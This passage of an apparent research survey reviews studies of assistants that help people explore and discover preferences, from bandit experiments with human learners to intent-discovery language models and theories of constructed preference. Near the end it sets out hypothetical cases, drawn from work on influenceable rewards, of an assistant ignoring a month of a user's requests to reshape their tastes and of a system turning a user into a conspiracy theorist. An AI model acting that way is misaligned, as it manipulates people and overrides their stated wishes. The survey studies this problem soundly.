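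Suppose the employee thinks that the rice and the sauce each add 2 to their enjoyment of a meal, when the rice adds 1 and the sauce 3. A plate with one portion of each gives them 4 on average, as they expected, so they could eat it every day without any systematic reason to change their mind. If they ate the rice alone, they would soon notice their mistake. Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider who knows the consumer's errors can stop learning with bundles of this kind, and that offering goods one at a time is best for learning.

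A provider can slow a consumer's learning, even without knowing what the consumer likes or believes, by offering bundles of already popular goods that the consumer has often had together. Bundles that break up the usual combinations speed up learning. In the model, the consumer's tastes are fixed, whereas in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), clicking on recommendations can change a user's original opinion.

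Popular items can crowd out others even when no one intends it. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) simulated users who could only roughly judge items before choosing them. Recommendations based on past consumption led users with different tastes to the same popular items, but hardly changed the variety of what each user consumed. Recommending the most popular items within each genre increased that variety considerably. The users didn't learn from what they tried, so the results don't show whether the extra variety would help people discover what they like.

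## Experiments with people who are learning

A simulated user follows whatever rule a programmer gives it, so it can't show how people respond to help. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which people learned a bandit while an algorithm made suggestions. Hadfield-Menell and Dragan worked on both this paper and the assistive bandit, and the same problem motivated both. People might not know how they feel about Romanian food until they visit a restaurant, and even then an unusually good or bad meal could mislead them.

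### Suggestions in a game with six slot machines

Pandya and colleagues recruited 52 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. The participants played a game with six slot machines. Every pull paid between 0 and 4 points, with different odds for each machine, and a game lasted 30 pulls. Participants played alone and with each of four algorithms. With an algorithm, each round had three steps:

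1. The person said which machine they wanted to play.
2. The program highlighted the machine that the algorithm would play, or several if it had no preference among them.
3. The person played any machine they liked.

Two of the algorithms were epsilon-greedy, one choosing at random in 10% of rounds and the other in 90%. The third followed the upper confidence bound rule. The fourth was a "horizon-aware" version of that rule, which explores less as the game goes on. On pull $n$, it adds this bonus to the average of a machine that the person has played $n_i$ times:

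$$\gamma \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

The factor $\gamma$ falls steadily from 1 on the first pull to 0 on the last, whereas the ordinary rule keeps it at 1. For a machine played once, the ordinary bonus rises from 2.1 points on the tenth pull to 2.5 on the 25th. Over the same pulls, the horizon-aware bonus falls from 1.5 to 0.4, because a discovery near the end of the game is worth little.

People playing alone had an average regret of 23 points, or about 0.8 per pull. In simulations without a person, the horizon-aware algorithm had a regret of 22, the ordinary upper confidence bound 23, and the two epsilon-greedy algorithms 36 and 40.

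Only the horizon-aware algorithm improved people's results, and people using its suggestions did better than they or the algorithm did alone. The ordinary upper confidence bound algorithm did as well as people did, but people did worse with its suggestions than without them. Their regret was 6 points higher with it than with the horizon-aware version, although the two algorithms' own regret differed by only 1 point. People did about as well with the epsilon-greedy algorithm that rarely explored as with the ordinary upper confidence bound, although epsilon-greedy's regret was 13 points higher when each algorithm worked alone.

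An algorithm's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help someone, and users' opinions may not be reliable either. Participants rated the horizon-aware algorithm most useful, at 4.8 on average, but they gave the ordinary upper confidence bound 4.2, even though they would have done better without it.

### Suggestions that people ignore at first

Participants changed their choice to match a suggestion only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game. One changed pull per game can't explain such large differences in regret. Pandya and colleagues found that the suggestions affected what people chose later.

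The researchers measured how many pulls people took to try a machine after the algorithm had suggested it. For comparison, they worked out what the algorithm would have suggested in the games that people played alone. People took 5.4 pulls on average to try the horizon-aware algorithm's choices when playing alone, and fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. For the epsilon-greedy algorithm that rarely explored, they took about 2.5 pulls whether or not they saw the suggestions.

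Suppose a canteen app suggests laksa on Monday, an employee orders soup instead, and on Wednesday they ask for laksa. An app that recorded Monday's order as a refusal would treat laksa as unwanted, even though the suggestion may have given the employee the idea of ordering it. In its second phase, the two-phase recommender of Yao and colleagues discards an option after one refusal, so it would never offer laksa again.

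The finding also complicates the assistive bandit, in which the person's next request depends only on the executed arms and their rewards. An assistant that can only suggest has much less control over the current round, but its suggestions may influence later requests even when the person ignores them. If $s_t$ is the suggestion in round $t$, the learning rule should probably be

$$h_t = H(a_1, r_1, s_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, s_{t-1})$$

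A request for laksa is then weaker evidence of the employee's own taste, because it may partly repeat what the assistant suggested. Pandya and colleagues conclude, more practically, that designers shouldn't assume a person will take a suggestion when they calculate its value.

The 4% figure may be specific to this design. Participants had to name a machine before they saw the suggestion, and people who have just stated a choice may be reluctant to change it. The experiment also didn't test how people react when an assistant overrules them. The algorithms had access to every reward, so they didn't have to infer anything from what people chose.

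Pandya and colleagues also suggest that people do best with an algorithm that explores as they do. They sorted the participants by hand into two groups. The 21 people in the first group tried nearly all the machines early and then settled on one or two, while the other 31 kept exploring at about the same rate throughout. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the horizon-aware algorithm. In the second group, 16% did, and 39% got their best score with the epsilon-greedy algorithm that rarely explored.

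This is weak evidence, because a person's best score in a few short games depends heavily on luck. If a machine's payouts typically vary by 1 point, luck alone typically moves the total for 30 pulls by about 5.5 points. On average, the second group did about equally well with the two algorithms.

The rewards were artificial too. The participants already knew that 3 points are better than 1, so they only had to learn how often each machine gave points. Someone who tries durian for the first time also has to work out how much they like it, and may need several tries to be sure.

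### How people explore without help

An assistant needs some idea of how the person would explore alone. Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring. In directed exploration, people choose an option because they know little about it. In random exploration, their choices become more variable, so they sometimes pick an option that looks worse. *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014) concludes that people can control both.

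The standard test is the Horizon Task, in which people play many short games with two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four pulls to control what the person knows about each machine. The person then has either one free choice or six. Exploring is useful only when the person has six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Psychologists therefore compare the first free choice in the two kinds of game.

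Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, analysed this task with 65 students. In their model, a person chooses the machine on the right if

$$\Delta R + A\,\Delta I + b + n > 0$$

Here $\Delta R$ is how much more the right-hand machine has paid on average. $\Delta I$ is 1 if the person has seen less of that machine, −1 if they have seen more, and 0 if they have seen both equally often. The information bonus $A$ measures directed exploration, $b$ is any preference for one side, and $n$ is random noise. Suppose the right-hand machine has paid 4 points less on average, and the person has seen it once and the other machine three times. If $A = 6$ and $b = 0$, the total before noise is +2, so they will probably choose the right-hand machine. If $A = 0$ instead, the total is −4, and they probably won't.

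Both the information bonus and the noise were larger when the students had six choices left. This is a problem for an assistant that uses the softmax formula with a fixed $\beta$, because people choose more variably when they have more time to use what they learn. A new employee would look less rational than one who is about to leave, even if both were equally good at choosing.

Some of this variation isn't random. Wang and Wilson gave the students the same opening pulls and payouts twice, several minutes apart and without telling them. If a student picked the worse-looking machine 20% of the time purely by chance, their two choices would differ in $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of such pairs. The students were more consistent than chance alone would make them. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability was a predictable response to what the students had seen, with an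 uncertainty range of 5% to 29%. A better model of the person could therefore explain some of the choices an assistant would otherwise dismiss as slips.

A rule that describes a particular person is harder to find. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, had 236 people play three kinds of bandit game, and 175 of them played again six weeks later. The measures of directed exploration had reliabilities of only 0.30 to 0.51, where 1 would mean that people differed from one another in exactly the same way both times. Someone who explored more than others in one game didn't necessarily do so in another, and the correlations between games were only 0.12 to 0.39. How often people switched options was more stable, with reliabilities of 0.56 to 0.69.

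After simplifying the models and combining the games, Witte and colleagues did find one stable trait, which was how closely people's choices followed their estimates of the rewards. People with better working memory scored higher on both this trait and directed exploration. Neither was significantly linked to how exploratory people said they were, so asking a new employee whether they are adventurous may not help much.

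Participants also often avoided uncertain options. In a game where the rewards kept changing, they did so in both sessions, even though seeking them out would have earned more. Such a learner resembles the pessimist who won't try a second drink, and would benefit from an assistant that explores for them.

Other experiments point to simpler habits. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* describes a novelty bonus that people give only to options they know nothing about, alongside more demanding strategies. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, seeking novelty explained most participants' behaviour better than seeking information did. After one bad curry, the employee still has a reason to order another under the upper confidence bound, because they have had only one, but not under a pure novelty bonus,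 because curry is no longer new to them.

None of the five learning rules that Chan and colleagues simulated fits all of these findings. An assistant for real people should therefore consider several rules at once and shouldn't assume that someone who explores films freely will do the same with food.

### A robot that plans what a person will learn

The learning rule that Tian and colleagues fitted to data describes how a person's current belief, $\theta_H$, changes with experience:

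$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L(\theta_H^0, x^{0:t+1}, u_H^{0:t})$$

The new belief depends on the person's initial belief, everything they have seen ($x$), and every command they have given ($u_H$). The function $f_L$ is a neural network trained on recordings of 12 people learning to steer a robot arm. The recordings didn't include the people's beliefs, so the network had to find beliefs that would make the people's commands sensible.

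Ten other people then steered the arm by moving a finger in front of a webcam, aiming for four goals laid out in a diamond on a table. The software made the arm drift to one side, and the participants had to learn to compensate. They made three attempts of about a minute with the arm following their commands, and three in which the robot executed the average of their command and its own. The arm drifted in a different direction in each condition so that people couldn't just reuse what they had learned.

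The robot chose its commands to maximise

$$-\lVert \theta_H - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

where $\theta^*$ describes how the arm really moves and $u$ is the command that the arm executes. The first term penalises the robot for errors in what the person believes, and the second for changing their command. Nothing in the formula rewards reaching the goals. The robot began by exaggerating the drift, which took the arm further off course but made the problem easier to notice.

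With this teaching, people's commands were closer to the best possible ones (p = 0.001), but the people didn't feel that they had improved more or understood the arm better. Both groups were small, and everyone in them had a technical background. Tian and colleagues measured the commands while the robot was still adjusting them, so the study doesn't show whether people would have steered better after the teaching ended.

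Exaggeration might backfire when people are learning their own tastes. Someone who learns that an arm drifts can correct for it even if the first demonstration overstated the drift. But an assistant that brought an employee an extremely hot curry to find out whether they liked spice might put them off curry altogether.

Tian and colleagues studied changing goals only in simulation. In one example, a person wants to put an object in one of three trays, but the robot can see that only one has room. A robot that assumed the person's goal was fixed soon gave up and followed their commands. A robot that expected the goal to change pushed harder toward the tray with room at first, and the person switched to that tray, so the robot had to help less later. However, the simulated person learned by treating the arm's movements as evidence of their own goal, so they would have switched to a full tray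 in the same way if the robot had pushed toward it.

### After the assistant leaves

The assistive bandit counts rewards only while the assistant is there. An employee who follows win-stay-lose-shift can eat well while the assistant stays. Once it leaves, they go back to losing 0.086 good lunches per day, because they consider only the last lunch when choosing the next. A greedy employee who had eaten fifty mostly good curries would probably keep ordering them.

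Designers could include this period in the objective. If the assistant stays for $T$ rounds and the person then chooses alone for $M$ more, the regret to minimise is

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T+M} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}), \qquad a_t = h_t \text{ for } t > T$$

An assistant with this objective would have more reason to let the employee try things. When $M$ is large, it should accept some extra poor lunches near the end of its stay if they leave the employee better able to choose alone.

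Recent experiments have tested what happens when people lose access to AI help, but they concern skills, not preferences. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the second, participants solved fraction problems with or without a chatbot that already had the answers. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. The chatbot group solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others. The chatbot group also skipped more, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

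The first experiment found a larger gap. People given the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those without it. This comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 people from the group without the chatbot and only 6 from the group with it. The second experiment fixed this by testing people before the help began. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people given the chatbot solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 8%, while those without it solved 89% and skipped 1%.

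How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. People chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. The tests came immediately after a session of 10 to 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts or how people behave when more is at stake.

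Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found weaker effects. They gave 124 people logic puzzles and randomly assigned them to no help, cheap help or more expensive help. Each request for help revealed the position of one object. When everyone later worked alone, the three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had been given cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group given no help. People who had spent more of their time working before they asked for help improved more. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for this, the number of requests made little difference.

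An assistant's design can reduce the harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students either a standard GPT-4 chatbot, a version with safeguards for learning, or neither. The standard chatbot raised grades in practice sessions by 48%, but when those students later worked alone, they scored 17% lower than students given neither. The version with safeguards raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

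These results don't carry over directly to tastes. An employee who eats a curry finds out how much they like it, whoever chose it, but a student who copies an answer gets no practice at fractions. The results apply more closely to the skill of exploring, which includes noticing that one bad curry proves little and deciding when to try another. If an assistant always makes these decisions, the employee may get to know the current menu well but have little practice for the next one. An experiment could test this by having people choose with an assistant from one menu and then alone from another, and comparing them with people who chose alone from both.

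## Language models that help people form a request

In writing and design, a language model can quickly explore on a person's behalf by showing them options instead of only asking what they want. Someone who asks for an essay can read three openings in a minute and reject them all, whereas someone who gets the wrong lunch has to wait until the next day to try another.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal. It feels wrong, so the person suggests "a unique tone". The assistant asks what kind, but the person doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional, and a toned-down version is too distant. The person realises only after several more turns that they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

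### When a question is worth asking

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it should bring to the final result. If $y$ is what the assistant produces, $U(y)$ is its value to the person, and $o$ is the person's answer, the value is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

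Suppose an essay could be restrained or emotional, and the assistant thinks the person is equally likely to prefer either. The right tone is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so guessing has an expected value of 0.5. If the person knows which tone they want, asking them raises this to 1, so the question is worth 0.5. If they don't know yet, they will say "I'm not sure" whichever tone they would turn out to like, so the question is worth nothing. If they would recognise the right tone when they read it, a sample paragraph in each tone would be worth 0.5, less the time it takes to read them.

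Questions work well when the person has a complete goal. M R and colleagues removed details from full descriptions of images and trained a language model to recover those details by questioning a simulated user who had the whole description. They tested it with 76 people who were trying to match a reference image. The trained model helped them get closer matches than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time.

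Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also assume that the user has a complete goal, $g$, and hasn't fully stated it. Standard training scores each response by itself, which favours an immediate answer over a question. CollabLLM scores a response, $m$, by how well the whole conversation is likely to turn out:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(\text{past turns},\, m,\, \text{future turns} \mid g)\right]$$

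The training program estimates this by simulating the next few turns, with another language model playing a user who knows $g$. The score $R^*$ rewards success at the task and an engaging conversation, and penalises length. This training improved task performance on document editing, coding and maths by an average of 18.5% over the best baseline. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. But the simulated user in the editing task had a finished article as the goal, so the model could learn that open questions get useful answers.

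### A simulated user who has to discover the goal

Kim and colleagues designed a different simulated user. Its goal consists of requirements, or intents, arranged in trees from vague to specific. In one of their trees, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which leads to both "includes a cat" and an indoor setting. The user begins with only a few vague intents. If $I_t$ is the set discovered by turn $t$, the intents that the user could discover next are the ones directly below:

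$$\mathcal{R}(I_t) = \{v : \mathrm{parent}(v) \in I_t,\ v \notin I_t\}$$

Each turn then works as follows:

1. The assistant responds with a question, a suggestion, or one or more drafts.
2. A language model compares the response with the intents that are within reach. If the response asks about an intent directly or includes it in a draft, the user discovers it, and the intents below it come within reach immediately.
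3. If the response offers only related alternatives, such as a dog when the intent is a cat, each alternative adds 0.25 to a score. If the score exceeds the intent's threshold, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1, the intent moves up one stage, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. Otherwise the threshold falls by the score, so near misses add up over several turns.
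4. The user replies. They can ask outright for an intent they have discovered and hint at one that is emerging. If the missing intent is still undiscovered, they can say only that something isn't right.

In this model, a user who has discovered "pet" but not "cat" can't answer "What kind of pet?" but could answer "Would you like a cat?", because the second question mentions cats. A question can therefore help as much as a draft if it is specific enough.

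The reward for a response of $n$ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) is

$$R = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\left(\lambda \max(0,\, n - \tau),\ 1\right)$$

The first part counts newly discovered intents, and the second penalizes length. For most of the training, $\tau$ was 250 and $\lambda$ was 0.001. The first 250 tokens therefore carried no penalty, a response of 750 tokens lost 0.5, and no response could lose more than 1, the reward for discovering one new intent.

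Suppose someone asks for a poem about an animal but would most like one about a cat indoors. The thresholds are 0.4 for "pet", 0.6 for "cat" and 0.5 for "indoors".

| Turn | Assistant's response | Effect on the user | What the user can say next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what kind of animal (20 tokens) | None | They aren't sure | 0 |
| 2 | Three openings, about a wolf, a whale and an eagle (400 tokens) | "Pet" is emerging, because 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 is more than 0.4 | Perhaps something tamer | −0.15 |
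| 3 | A poem about a dog asleep by the kitchen stove (250 tokens) | "Pet" and "indoors" are discovered, and the threshold for "cat" falls from 0.6 to 0.35 | They like having a pet indoors, but perhaps another kind | 2 |

If the assistant next offered a rabbit and a parrot, the score would be 0.5 and the intent "cat" would be classed as emerging. If it offered a cat instead, the user would discover that intent at once.

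The second response has a lower reward than the first, although only the second brought the user closer to knowing what they want. The formula counts only intents that the user fully discovers in the current turn. A reward that accounted for later turns, as CollabLLM's does, could also credit the three openings for the hint that led to the dog.

### Results with simulated users

Kim and colleagues built the trees from existing stories, news articles, and drawings in SVG, a graphics code. A language model listed the requirements each work met, made them gradually vaguer, and arranged them into trees, with an average of 27 intents per work. Each of the three domains had 500 works for training and 100 for testing.

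To create the training data, two existing models each responded to the simulated user in every turn, and the reward determined which response was better. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, learned to imitate the better responses and then to prefer them to the worse ones. Qwen was also trained directly on the reward with reinforcement learning.

The baselines were the untrained models, the same models instructed to help users discover what they want, and CollabLLM, which is also based on Llama. Each test conversation lasted five turns. The discovery score is the share of intents that the user discovered, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. The satisfaction score is the share of the most specific intents that the final work met, excluding those that no model met. The table gives discovery, then satisfaction, as percentages for the versions with the most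 training.

| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing | Average tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 32.5 | 3,330 |
| Llama, instructed | 37.7 / 26.4 | 43.6 / 33.5 | 40.0 / 30.9 | 3,070 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 / 28.0 | 45.8 / 33.7 | 43.0 / 29.9 | 3,080 |
| Llama, DiscoverLLM | 42.4 / 28.4 | 49.0 / 35.9 | 51.6 / 37.0 | 2,770 |
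| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 / 30.4 | 40.7 / 33.7 | 47.0 / 32.0 | 3,590 |
| Qwen, instructed | 39.0 / 30.8 | 41.3 / 33.8 | 47.0 / 35.6 | 2,880 |
| Qwen, DiscoverLLM | 45.2 / 33.7 | 48.2 / 35.5 | 48.7 / 38.6 | 2,380 |

On average, DiscoverLLM's discovery score was 3.4 points higher than the best Llama baseline and 4.9 points higher than the best Qwen baseline, with about 17% fewer tokens in both cases. Kim and colleagues report relative improvements of over 10%, choosing the best trained version separately for each score. Llama did not improve in technical writing. In creative writing, it helped users discover more but satisfied slightly fewer of their intents.

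The instruction to help users discover what they want had opposite effects on the two models. It made Qwen offer concrete options, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score in drawing fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. CollabLLM scored below untrained Llama in all three domains, which Kim and colleagues also attribute to clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer.

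In creative writing, the version of Qwen with the highest discovery score alternated more than the others between single drafts and sets of options. Untrained Qwen nearly always produced one draft at a time, while a version trained only to imitate good responses often offered several options three turns in a row. Once a user has recognised a direction, a single revised draft can reveal the next, more specific choice.

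The length penalty had little effect in a separate comparison. Removing it raised Qwen's average discovery score from 46.6% to 48.7% and increased token use by about 2%.

Learning to offer options didn't make the model worse at helping users who already had a goal. On 50 articles in CollabLLM's editing test, the trained Llama's final documents were closer to the target than CollabLLM's, with a similarity score of 0.274 compared with 0.214.

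### Results with people

Kim and colleagues also asked 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of the three kinds of Qwen model. In the DiscoverLLM group, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. People using DiscoverLLM also rated their finished writing higher and tended to be satisfied sooner, by the third turn.

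The participants' comments are more informative than the ratings. The untrained model followed commands but repeated itself and made only minor changes. Some people felt the instructed model wasted time before starting. DiscoverLLM produced drafts and suggestions from the beginning. However, some people found its options overwhelming or too standardised, and one complained that it removed an idea they had asked it to adjust.

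### Examples, explanations and careless reading

In DiscoverLLM, a question that names the right option is enough for the user to recognise it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that whether a question is enough depends on the feature. A shopper can usually state a price limit when asked, may need to see several necklines before choosing one, and may need an explanation of viscose before forming a view on it.

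They tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation, though being asked a second time might have been enough for some. Different people needed different kinds of help with the same feature, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of what to ask and what to show.

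Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models with simulated shoppers who needed all three kinds of help. The shopper had to pick the right item from the model's final five recommendations. GPT-5.2 and its shopper succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, but only 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. All five models showed examples, but they often left out features the shopper hadn't yet considered, and none explained technical features without being asked. When the researchers substituted complete product descriptions during the conversation, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

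*AcCoRD* (2026) tests preferences that arise only when the assistant mentions something new. For example, a runner may not know that some shoes have carbon-fibre plates until the assistant shows them a pair. In simulated shopping, five models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on preferences that the user had but hadn't stated, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on preferences of this new kind. Telling the models to consider what they were unsure about did not consistently help. The gap was smaller in travel booking, perhaps because each booking had only about 14 options, while the shop had over a million products.

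Even questions that people can answer may lead them to review the response less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. This half felt better understood, but they reviewed the response for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 for the others. They also accepted more responses unchanged, including 52% of those that broke a stated requirement, compared with 39% for the others. Reviewing less carefully would be especially harmful for someone who is still forming a preference, because they learn what they want by examining the drafts.

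Keeping earlier drafts in view may also help, because people can then compare them. *Conversations in Space* (2026) describes PromptCanvas, a system that turns prompts and intermediate results into separate pieces that people can keep, combine and revise.

### What the simulated user leaves out

Language models did most of the judging in the DiscoverLLM simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the intent trees, Gemini 3 Flash played the user and identified what each response had revealed, and GPT-5.1 scored the final works. People checked a sample of the trees and found that about 86% of the linked pairs concerned the same aspect of the work. In about 85% of those, the lower intent was more specific. When Kim and colleagues replaced Gemini, DiscoverLLM still led the best Llama baseline, by 4.4 points with a GPT model and 2.8 with a Claude model.

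However, these replacements were also models playing a role, and the realism of simulated users seems to matter most for open-ended tasks. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with their more realistic simulated user and another with a role-playing model. In creative writing, the first assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements on a checklist. In maths and coding, the two did not differ significantly.

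The simulated user also never abandons an intent after discovering it. In their study with people, Kim and colleagues found such reversals, like a switch from free verse to rhyme, in only 4 of the 75 conversations. But the sessions took about 15 minutes on average, and people may change their minds more often over a longer project. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who added details, revised them and switched tasks. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%, even though the user always ended by asking for the answer to the original problem.

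The most basic limit is that the simulated user's intents exist before the conversation starts. Because each tree comes from a finished work, the assistant can lead the user towards that work but can't give them a new goal. If the work is a poem about a cat, the simulated user won't be satisfied with a poem about a dog, though a real person might be. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may start with no direction and form their intents entirely through the interaction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. One participant wrote that DiscoverLLM had "anticipated what I was thinking", but people might say the same of an assistant that had given them the idea.

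## Whether the assistant reveals a preference or creates one

Like DiscoverLLM's simulated users, the people in the bandit models have fixed tastes from the start, so an assistant that explores can only help them discover those tastes. But if experience forms or changes tastes, the assistant's exploration may give someone a taste they would not otherwise have had.

### Tastes that practice uncovers

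The economist Charles Plott defended the assumption of fixed tastes in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable, coherent preferences, but biases can keep their choices from reflecting those preferences in an unfamiliar task. With enough incentive and practice, they make considered choices that match their preferences.

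Experiments with repeated choices give this some support. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, but *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites several experiments in which such biases shrank with repetition. In one experiment on risky choices, repetition reduced inconsistencies only when people got feedback.

Delaney and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 646 people bought bread and fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. A unit of bread always earned 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80, but buyers saw only a rough guess of it until they had bought one. They reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds, as Plott's hypothesis predicts. But they also tried fewer new fruits over time, and some never tried fruits they would have benefited from buying. A buyer who saw a guess of 55 for a fruit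 worth 78 had little reason to give up bread for it. Buyers corrected guesses that were too high when they bought the fruit, but they tended not to test guesses that were too low, so they became too pessimistic about what they hadn't tried.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, show mathematically that choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what the person would like best. The experiment with invented fruits can't show whether people have real tastes before they try things, because the researchers assigned every fruit's value.

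Cyert and DeGroot proposed an early formal version of the discovery view, called adaptive utility, in the 1970s and illustrated it in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987). The chooser has a utility function $u(x, \theta)$ but doesn't know $\theta$. They choose by expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(x,\theta)]$, and update it by Bayes' rule after each experience.

Suppose the soup is worth 0.5 to the employee, and the curry is worth either 0.9 or 0, with equal probability. The employee will learn which after trying it once. The curry's expected utility is 0.45, so the employee should order soup if only one lunch remains. With two lunches left, trying the curry first gives an expected total of $0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.15$, compared with 1 for two soups. Cyert and DeGroot describe this kind of exploration as an investment that yields information. If the first curry is good,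 the curry's expected utility doubles from 0.45 to 0.9, although $\theta$ has not changed.

Houlding (2008) writes in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* that the theory developed little for decades. In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) later gave axioms for a chooser who learns how much they like something by consuming it.

### Answers that depend on the question

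Many psychologists doubt that there is always a fixed $\theta$ to find. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. His main evidence is that two equivalent ways of asking can produce opposite answers.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked gamblers in a Las Vegas casino to choose between bets, using chips worth 25 cents each. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one. An assistant would conclude that these players preferred the safer bet if it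 learned from their choices, but the riskier bet if it learned from their prices.

Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. When they choose, they pay more attention to the odds.

In 1979, Plott and David Grether set out to discredit these results as applied to economics. They tested 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running the experiment, and the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This result fits both views. A supporter of Plott could say that the markets helped people discover their preferences, but harsh penalties would also teach people to give consistent answers if they had no preference to begin with.

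The reversals aren't limited to gambling. In a study Slovic describes, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. He applies the constructive view to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. Lunch probably fits the discovery view better, since the employee gets quick feedback and can try again the next day. People choosing a career get neither, so an assistant that helps them should expect its questions to shape their answers. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who design surveys about the value of the environment should work as "architects" rather than "archaeologists", helping people build a view they can defend because they may not already have a finished one.

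### When the assistant can change the reward

In adaptive utility, experience changes only what the person believes about $\theta$. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let $\theta$ itself change. If $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ the assistant's action, the next state and the next $\theta$ follow the probabilities

$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

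The assistant's action can therefore affect how the person judges later actions. The same action can also have two different rewards, $R_\theta$ and $R_{\theta'}$, depending on the state of mind in which the person judges it.

This undermines regret as a measure of success, because regret compares every choice with a best arm that never changes. Suppose the employee enjoys the curry on 80% of days and the soup on 50%, but 20 soups in a row would make them enjoy soup on 95% of days. Over those 20 days, they would have 6 fewer good lunches on average than if they had eaten curry. Each later soup would add an average of 0.15 good lunches compared with curry, making up the loss after 40 more lunches. An assistant that maximised good lunches over a year would therefore ignore a month of requests for curry, and the employee would end up happier with their food. Whether the assistant has helped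 depends on whether the employee's original taste or their new one should count.

Carroll and colleagues give a starker example. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. The original Bob values each round in which the system leaves him alone at 10 and each round of conspiracy theories at −100. The converted Bob values them at −100 and 100. Over two rounds, the totals are:

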